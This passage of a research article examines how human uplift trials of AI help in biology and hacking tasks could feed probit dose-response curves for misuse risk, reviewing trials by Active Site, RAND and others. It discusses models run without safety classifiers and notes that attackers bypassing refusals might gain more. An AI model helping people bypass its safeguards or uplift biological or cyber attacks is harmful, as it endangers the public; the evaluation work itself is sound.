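# Using human uplift trials to build dose-response curves for AI misuse

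## What are an uplift trial and a dose-response curve?

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI system. AI developers and governments use these trials to test, among other things, whether a large language model makes it easier for an untrained person to produce a biological agent or break into a computer network. A dose-response curve is a much older tool that toxicologists use to show how the probability of an outcome, such as the death of an insect, rises with the amount of exposure.

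If uplift trial results could serve as points on a dose-response curve, someone assessing the harm from AI misuse could use the curve to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed at a given level of AI help, including levels that no trial has tested. Nobody appears to have published such a curve.

### Uplift trials

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to an AI arm, where they may use the AI, or a control arm, where they have only the internet or other ordinary tools. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance in skill or motivation, and simply comparing users with non-users would mix those differences with the effect of the AI.

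The researchers also choose an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure eight outcomes and report only the two that showed an effect, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, gives as an example of selective reporting.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in human uplift studies, which covered 16 separate studies. Fifteen were randomized trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven aimed in some way to evaluate worst-case misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants.

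Uplift is the change in performance that AI access causes, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it suggests improvement, and some studies find none.

Researchers can state the size of an effect in several ways, which give different numbers for the same result. Suppose that 200 novices, people with little or no training in the field, attempt a task, with 100 in each arm. Ten people in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm reach the endpoint. The baseline success rate, the share of the control arm that succeeds, is 10%.

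- The difference is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points, or ten extra successes for every hundred people with access.
- The risk ratio is 20% ÷ 10% = 2.
- The odds ratio compares successes with failures. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the AI arm and 10 to 90, or 0.11, in the control arm, which gives 0.25 ÷ 0.11 = 2.25.

The risk ratio is the easiest of these to explain, and it provides the multiplier that models of attack risk often need. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the expected probability without it. But the baseline success rate caps the risk ratio. If 10% of people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 10, and if 60% do, it cannot exceed 1.67. The odds ratio has no such cap. It also treats success and failure symmetrically.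 Counting failures instead of successes turns an odds ratio of 2.25 into its reciprocal, 0.44, whereas the risk ratio goes from 2 for success to 0.89 (80% ÷ 90%) for failure, which looks like a much weaker effect. However, readers tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, and so overstate the effect unless success is rare in both arms.

All of these figures normally describe the effect of being offered the AI. Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect, and it includes people in the AI arm who barely used the tool. It may be the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model, but it is awkward for a dose-response curve because being offered help is different from receiving it.

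### Dose-response curves

Toxicologists faced a problem similar to that of trial designers. An insect either dies or survives, so an experimenter learns very little about a poison from a single insect. Insects also differ in how much poison it takes to kill them, so no poison has a single "minimal lethal dose" that is just enough to kill, with anything slightly smaller being harmless. Early workers tried to state such a dose for each poison, but the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan objected in 1927 that anyone used to measuring toxicity knows there isn't one (cited in Finney's 1952 *Probit Analysis*, the standard textbook on the method). Toxicologists could instead give different doses to different batches of insects and count the share of each batch that responded.

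One of Finney's examples uses results that the entomologist J. T. Martin published in 1942 for the insecticide rotenone, sprayed on chrysanthemum aphids. Even this test needed a defined endpoint, so an aphid counted as affected if it was dead, dying or unable to walk more than a few steps. The last column of the table below gives the shares of affected aphids predicted by the kind of curve explained next.

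| Concentration (mg per litre) | Aphids sprayed | Affected | Share affected | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 14% |
| 3.8 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 33% |
| 5.1 | 46 | 24 | 52% | 53% |
| 7.7 | 49 | 42 | 86% | 79% |
| 10.2 | 50 | 44 | 88% | 90% |

The usual curve for such data is the probit curve:

P = Φ(a + b·x)

Here P is the probability of a response and x is the dose, often on a logarithmic scale. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The inverse of Φ turns a probability into its probit value, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about −1.64 for 5%. A plot of P against x is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle. A plot of the probit values against x is a straight line with height a at x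 = 0 and slope b.

The median dose is the value of x at which half the subjects respond. Since Φ(0) is 50%, a + b·x must equal 0 at the median, which gives x = −a/b. For the aphids, with x as the base-10 logarithm of concentration, a = −2.75 and b = 4 fit well. The median is then x = 2.75 ÷ 4 = 0.69, which corresponds to a concentration of about 4.9 mg per litre. This is close to the value Finney read from a line he drew by eye.

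The biologist C. I. Bliss proposed the name "probit" in 1934, but the idea is older. Finney traces it to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 used the same conversion for experiments in which people judged which of two weights was heavier. Bliss added 5 to every probit value so that biologists could avoid negative numbers, which is why 50% appears as 5 in older books. Current software generally does not add the 5.

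Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, also gave the curve an interpretation. He supposed that each insect has an individual lethal dose, the smallest amount just sufficient to kill it. Finney's word for this is tolerance. An insect responds if the dose is at least as large as its tolerance, so the share that responds at dose x equals the share whose tolerance is x or less. If tolerances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that share is

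P = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

which is the probit curve with b = 1/σ and a = −μ/σ. The median dose −a/b is then simply μ, the average tolerance. If 38 of 40 beetles die, to take Bliss's illustration, the dose lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average tolerance, because 95% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

The slope therefore measures how similar the subjects' tolerances are. A steep curve means that most subjects respond at nearly the same dose. In the aphid data, b = 4 implies a σ of 0.25 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 1.8 in concentration, so roughly two thirds of the aphids had tolerances between 2.7 and 8.7 mg per litre.

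Bliss reported that raw doses very seldom gave a straight line, while logarithms of doses did in the great majority of cases tested. Finney treated the logarithm as a convenience that needs no deeper justification. He also noted that other S-shaped curves, such as the logistic, fit nearly as well as the one based on the bell curve, and that only very large amounts of data could distinguish them. The curves differ most close to 0% and 100%. An insecticide maker can tolerate this uncertainty at the low end, but it matters far more for misuse, where the baseline probability of success may be very small and the question is how fast it rises.

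### The same curve in earthquake engineering

Engineers use an identical formula for buildings, under the name of a fragility function. Porter (2017), in *When Addressing Epistemic Uncertainty in a Lognormal Fragility Function*, writes the probability that a structure reaches a given state of damage, when the ground shakes with intensity x, as

P = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

This is the probit curve with the natural logarithm of shaking intensity as the dose. A building's capacity corresponds to an insect's tolerance. θ is the median capacity, the intensity at which the chance of damage is 50%, and β is the spread of capacities on the log scale. OpenQuake's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, from the documentation for a family of earthquake-risk tools, describes the model as the most widely used in earthquake engineering.

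Toxicologists mostly want to compare poisons. Engineers want to know what losses to expect, and the fragility function is one part of that calculation. Seismologists estimate how often shaking of each intensity strikes a site. The engineer multiplies each frequency by the probability of damage at that intensity, adds up the products over all intensities, and gets an expected rate of failure per year. If G(x) is the yearly rate of earthquakes that shake the site with intensity x or more, the rate of failure is

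λ = ∫ Φ(ln(x/θ)/β) · |dG(x)/dx| dx

Multiplying the rate by the cost of a failure gives the expected annual loss. This approach is attractive because if the estimate of earthquake frequency changes, the engineer can replace G without changing the fragility function.

Data from real earthquakes is also less evenly spread than an experimenter would choose. Porter describes records of about 1,500 mechanical, electrical and plumbing components shaken between 1971 and 1999, most of them at intensities where the chance of failure was below 20%. He advises analysts who add uncertainty to a fragility function to keep the curve nearly fixed in that low range, where the evidence lies, and to let the upper part move. Data on attackers would probably be concentrated at the low end of the curve too.

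### Putting AI help on the horizontal axis

Someone modelling losses from AI misuse has the same kind of problem as the engineer. They need to know how many people attempt an attack and how much AI help those people have, how likely an attempt is to succeed at each level of help, and how much damage a successful attack does. A fragility function for AI help would give the second of these, the probability of success at each level of help.

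| | Toxicology | Earthquake engineering | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Amount of poison | Intensity of shaking | Amount of AI help |
| Response | Death | Damage of a given severity | Success at a harmful task |
| What varies between subjects | Tolerance of the insect | Capacity of the building | Help the attacker needs in order to succeed |
| Median dose | Kills half the insects | Damages half the buildings | Lets half the attackers succeed |

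A curve would let the proportional effect of AI help vary with a group's baseline success rate, whereas a single multiplier keeps it fixed. In the invented trial above, the probit values of the two success rates are −1.28 for the control arm and −0.84 for the AI arm, a probit shift of 0.44. Suppose that the same AI help moves every group of attackers by 0.44. A group with a baseline of 1% then rises to about 3%, a tripling, and a group with a baseline of 50% rises to 67%, a gain of about a third. A modeller who applied the trial's risk ratio of 2 to both groups would understate the effect on the first and predict certain success for the second. Trials would have to test whether the shift is the same for every group.

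The analogy is imperfect in several ways. One is that some attackers succeed with no AI at all, whereas all the aphids sprayed without rotenone survived. If the dose is on an ordinary scale, the formula already accounts for this baseline, because at x = 0 it gives Φ(a), where a is the probit value of the baseline. On a logarithmic scale, zero help is at minus infinity, where the curve gives a probability of zero, so the modeller must add the baseline separately, much as toxicologists adjust for insects that would have died anyway.

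The tolerance reading also assumes that a large enough dose affects everyone. Some would-be attackers lack money, equipment or nerve, and no amount of advice would change that, so a curve for all would-be attackers would level off below 100%. More help also doesn't always mean more success, because the help may be wrong or waste the attacker's time.

Finney also allowed that an individual's tolerance may vary from one occasion to another, and an experiment that gives each subject one dose cannot separate this variation from lasting differences between subjects. The distinction hardly matters for an insecticide, but it matters for attackers because they can try again. A 20% success rate in a trial could mean that 20% of participants have the necessary skill, in which case the other 80% will keep failing with the same help. It could also mean that everyone has a 20% chance on each independent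 attempt, in which case about two thirds will have succeeded after five attempts.

Martin's test gave similar aphids five doses of rotenone, all measured on one scale, and included a control. An uplift trial with two arms supplies only two points, and a straight line passes through any two points, so the trial cannot show whether the probit curve fits. The dose axis also has no agreed unit, since "access to a chatbot" is a condition rather than a quantity. More points would have to come from trials with more arms, or from combining different trials, in which the AI system, the task and the participants all change at once. Whether such results can share a curve depends first on what the trials measured and found.

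## What have the biology trials found?

Biology trials mainly test participants either at a computer, where they answer questions or write plans, or in a laboratory, where they do practical work. Two trials published in February 2026, one of each kind, gave participants much the same AI models and got very different results. AI more than tripled the share of questions that novices answered correctly in the computer trial, but in the laboratory trial it made no clear difference to whether they could complete a set of tasks that resembles making a virus.

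### Answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or exercises. "In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. Novices with AI could use several models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

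Two groups took part. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one longer exercise that involved coding, either with AI or without it.

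AI improved novices' scores on seven of the eight benchmarks, often by a wide margin. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the troubleshooting of virology experiments, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with AI beat experts who could search the internet but not use AI, who scored 22.2% and 31.0% on these tests. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

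Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval they give for this figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. The adjusted success rates are about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, so the risk ratio is about 3.4, which is still large.

The written results also come from only ten people. They answered many questions, so the trial gives useful evidence about how AI's effect varies between questions, but much less about how it varies from person to person.

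The exception among the benchmarks was a long virology exercise, on which participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on. They suspect that this removed most of the searching and left participants to interpret the paper. They had also mistakenly left out a required part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, some of the gain on other benchmarks came from AI's ability to find information, and giving the control group better sources would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

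### Writing attack plans

In other trials, participants plan an attack and experts grade the plans. RAND, an American research institute, ran one in 2024 and found no significant difference between plans written with a language model and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

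Anthropic's trials of its own models have found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues report that novices in Anthropic's 2025 trials showed notable uplift on a task about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They also note that such studies had been small, some with 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic said that even the best plan from its early 2025 work contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

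More recently, Anthropic has tested people with PhD-level training in biology. It reported a 1.97-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4.5 over the internet alone on a task about reconstructing a virus on paper. In 2026, it reported a study of 33 people in which average scores were 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without AI. The markers judged none of the plans fully viable.

This last detail shows why such results are hard to place on a dose-response curve. A score of 0.64 means that a plan earned 64% of the available marks, but the curve has to show the probability that a plan works. A plan that is mostly right may still have almost no chance of success if it contains one fatal error. If the endpoint had been a fully viable plan, the response would have been 0% in both arms, even though AI raised the average mark by about 70%.

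### The largest laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI systems had overtaken specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial. The trial was meant to test whether this knowledge would let novices do practical work they otherwise could not.

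Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. So "novice" here means someone with little hands-on practice, who may still know a fair amount of biology.

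An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Everyone had already taken four hours of general training in how to use language models. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them attempt each task as often as they liked.

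The control arm could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but filters blocked access to language models. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release in August. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain a weak result.

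There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, or measuring out very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive over several generations
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The core sequence consisted of cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic code. The trial's primary endpoint (its main outcome) was success at all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Participants who dropped out were counted as failing any task they had not finished.

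| Task | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
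| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

In a survey before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Far fewer did in both arms, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from cutting it by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The data are therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but the interval is too wide to show whether AI gave a useful benefit or none.

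The small deficit in the AI arm also depends on very few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced virus completed at least two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people in the AI arm produced virus, compared with nine in the control arm. But only four of the 14 also completed the third task, cloning, compared with five of the nine.

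The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to the AI arm would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded, and the probability of a gap at least that favourable arising by chance was 2.5%. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after randomization, which can make the arms less alike, and because the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. But the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

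After the laboratory work had ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original amount, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so the change should not have favoured either. Like any success rate on a curve, the 11.8% baseline depends partly on the threshold for success, but here the researchers chose the threshold after the work was done.

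### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added a post-hoc analysis, one they had not planned before the trial. They fitted a statistical model to every participant's success or failure at all five tasks, allowing participants to differ in skill and tasks to differ in difficulty. They also assumed that AI has related, though not identical, effects on the tasks, so that data from a task with many successes, such as cell culture, help to estimate the effect on a task with few.

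For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.69 and 2.35. The observed ratio is 0.79, but the estimate is above 1 because the model uses all five tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of them. For a hypothetical new task of the same type, the estimate is 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The raw comparison for the core sequence has the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence.

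The researchers chose this model from four candidates according to how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar pooled estimates. Still, the pooled risk ratio of 1.42 is a prediction for a task that nobody attempted, and its meaning depends on how hard that task is. Baseline success rates in the trial ranged from 7% to 78%. At a baseline of 78%, the risk ratio could not exceed 1.29 even if everyone using AI succeeded. The success rates for each task are therefore a better starting point for a dose-response curve than the pooled ratio.

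Success and failure are also crude measures when most people fail. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, from starting work to final success, and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the completion of cloning. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps and puts the AI arm ahead at 16. The researchers also used a second model to estimate the probability that AI increased a participant's odds of getting further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task.

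The lead at 21 of 22 steps is limited evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so if a few more people in one arm start well, that arm will be ahead at several steps in a row. The result still suggests that AI helped people begin tasks and get through the early stages. Some of them might have finished with more time, but an eight-week trial cannot show this.

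### A pilot study at Los Alamos

The other detailed laboratory results come from a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Its ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, and none had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. The three-day task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and those who failed could try a second time.

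Three of the five people in the AI arm completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control arm. After two attempts, four people in the AI arm and three in the control arm had finished, although one passage in the paper implies that only two in the control arm had. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI arm and two in the control arm. The risk ratio is therefore 3 for completion at the first attempt, 1.33 for completion within two attempts and 1.5 for confirmed protein.

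None of these ratios is good evidence of an effect. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least as favourable to the AI arm as the observed one about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both arms and means the control arm's rate is not a true baseline.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and argue that such work should focus on how AI changes what people do. They found, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. They also concluded that the task was too easy to be a good test, since most people in the control arm could finish it.

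Baseline success rates differed widely between the two laboratory trials. On a three-day task with expert help at hand, two or three of the five people in the control arm succeeded, depending on the endpoint. In the Active Site trial, 5 of 76 completed the core sequence. Both groups were novices who had only the internet, so knowing that participants are novices with internet access is not enough to determine the baseline success rate.

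### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Differences between AI models are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two trials of February 2026, because both gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and struggle to learn from text. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from a written conversation.

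The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. The AI arm had its clearest advantage in cell culture, even though that task requires careful handling and an eye for whether cells are healthy. It did slightly worse than the control arm at cloning, even though cloning begins with working out which pieces of DNA fit together, which people can do at a computer. Hong and colleagues noted that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for cloning.

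In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which examined the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people had requested materials for the cloning task, and 56 of those had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the practical work.

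But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Dividing by the original 56 instead would have given 21%.

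The recount changes the likely explanation for the trial's result but not the result itself, since 12 people in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm still completed the task. About half of those who requested materials had made the wrong choice at a step that required no manual skill. Participants may sometimes have misread or ignored good advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The 41% may still overstate novices' practical skill, because people who made the right choices despite unreliable advice may also have been better than average in the laboratory.

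Novices can fail to get good answers out of a model, as well as being misled by wrong ones. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants received well-defined questions that they could pass straight to the AI. Even then, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense, all of which require some knowledge of the subject.

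A medical trial shows that this difficulty can arise without any laboratory work. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 1,300 people read accounts of a patient's symptoms, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. Those with AI did no better than those who used other sources, even though the models do very well on tests of medical knowledge. Participants often did not know what information to give the model, and its replies contained both good and bad advice. The task took place entirely in text, so a lack of manual skill cannot explain the result.

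Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used AI and how well they did at cell culture, which suggests that elicitation is not only a matter of effort. Between the second and eighth weeks, as they gained experience with the AI, people in the AI arm came to think it had helped them less than they had first believed, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them.

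The choice of endpoint widens the gap further. In the computer-based trial, each additional correct answer raised a participant's score. In the Active Site trial, an improvement in one core task counted towards the primary endpoint only if the participant also succeeded at the other two. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 30% to 36%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 2.7% to 4.7%. The risk ratio would be larger for the sequence (1.73) than for a single task (1.2), but in an arm of 77 people the expected number of successes would rise only from about two to fewer than four, and chance variation could easily hide a real benefit of that size.

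### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the conversations. For the cloning task, a 2026 model recommended the correct pieces of DNA and method, where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Mid-2025 models also did much worse than 2026 models on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

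A rough calculation illustrates the possible effect of better advice. If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the arm's 77 participants (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control arm. The risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that everyone would follow good advice and that the people who chose the wrong pieces or method were as capable in the laboratory as those who chose correctly. It also covers only one task. But it suggests that the poor result for cloning may reflect a weakness of mid-2025 models that later ones have partly overcome.

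No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. It is much cheaper to show that a newer model answers old questions better than to show that novices achieve more with it, and the medical trial showed that better answers need not lead to better results for users. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes a new trial about every six months to check the benchmark results gathered between trials.

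The post also argues that most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward once a trial is under way. Adding models could be more useful for a dose-response curve than repeating the same two-arm design. A trial that assigned an older model to one arm, a newer one to another and none to a third would test all three conditions on the same tasks, in the same laboratory and with similar people.

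## What have the cyber trials found?

The main randomized trial of AI help with hacking found no clear evidence that 2025 chatbots enabled people to complete a simulated attack. The largest laboratory trial in biology had a similar result. But less than six months after the hacking trial ended, its researchers reported that AI agents, which do the work themselves instead of advising a person, could solve every challenge in it within an hour.

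### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of them also appeared in the Active Site trial.

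RAND divided participants into novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden "flag" as proof. The trial had three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of questions that led them through a simulated attack from start to finish.

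On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on chain completion were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices benefit more.

RAND's summary of the trial reports the two gains but not the success rates, the number of people in each tier or the confidence intervals. The success rates matter because a gain of 18 points can represent very different effects. A rise from 5% to 23% would give a risk ratio of 4.6 and a probit shift of 0.91, while a rise from 40% to 58% would give a risk ratio of 1.45 and a probit shift of 0.46.

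For the same reason, the gains of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants do not establish that AI helped novices more. Technical participants may have had little room to improve on the easiest chain. For instance, a rise in their completion rate from 93% to 98% would be a probit shift of 0.58, which is larger than the shift for novices who went from 40% to 58%.

Chance could also account for much of the difference. If each arm contained 40 novices, and 40% of the control arm and 58% of the AI arm finished the easiest chain, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to 40 percentage points. The difference between the two tiers' gains would be even less certain, because it combines the sampling error of both.

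The failures on the harder chains leave open whether AI made any difference there. If AI had raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase and a probit shift of about 1, the researchers would still expect no successes among the 78 people in the control arm and only one or two among the 78 in the AI arm. A task that almost nobody can do is therefore a poor way to detect even a large effect, although the result does rule out that chatbots made the harder attacks easy for these participants.

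RAND also measured speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. These ratios could understate the benefit if AI helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have failed, because their times would raise the AI group's average. Faster work could also raise an attacker's overall chance of success, since someone who needs half as long for each attempt can make twice as many in the same time.

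### Getting started and carrying out the attack

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack. The Active Site trial had a similar pattern.

Whether AI helps with only the first step or with every step affects what a trial implies about longer attacks. Suppose participants must answer five questions in order, each one unlocking the next. In the control arm, 40% answer the first question, and 80% of those who reach any later question answer it, so about 16% finish. If AI raises the share who answer the first question to 70% and changes nothing else, about 29% finish, a risk ratio of 1.75. AI would produce almost the same ratio if it made people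 12% more likely to succeed at every question, because 1.12⁵ is about 1.76. With ten questions, however, the ratio would still be 1.75 if AI helped only with the first question, but about 3.1 if it helped with every question.

Comparing how people did on the later questions is not enough to separate the two effects. If AI gets more people past the first question, the AI arm will still include weaker participants whose counterparts in the control arm have dropped out, which could make AI look less useful on later questions than it is. Some of the early benefit might also matter less outside a trial, because a determined attacker needs less encouragement than a volunteer who can give up without consequences.

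Safeguards reduced the help that participants in the RAND trial received. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of this group needed three or more follow-up messages. Active Site, by contrast, gave its participants models without the usual safety classifiers. The RAND result therefore applies to models with their safeguards in place, and attackers who bypassed them or used a model without any might have gained more.

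### A smaller study of novices

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) found a clearer benefit by counting steps instead of completed attacks. A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on programs written by others. The study compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 language models with novices who had only the internet. Its 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

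The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, but the result depends on the method of analysis. When Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight, they estimated a 59% probability that a participant with code would do better than one without. The interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which would mean no difference. They attribute this to the small number of tasks. Their abstract does not describe how they assigned participants to the two conditions, so it is unclear whether the trial was randomized.

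Like Aguirre and colleagues, they report that weaker participants gained more. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain could be an artefact. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without the code, some people near the bottom would have had bad luck and would probably have done better on another attempt even without the code.

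An average gain of 0.88 steps cannot go directly on a dose-response curve, because people can get one step further without anyone finishing all the steps. The marks for written attack plans cannot go directly on the curve either.

Few other studies measure how AI affects human attackers. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) has participants alternate between working with and without a language model, but their task is to repair security flaws. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one of the authors, a student with no hacking experience, for almost a year. She used an AI agent system on challenges from an Austrian competition. They compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same challenges, but ran no statistical tests because one person cannot represent novices in general.

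### The re-test with agents

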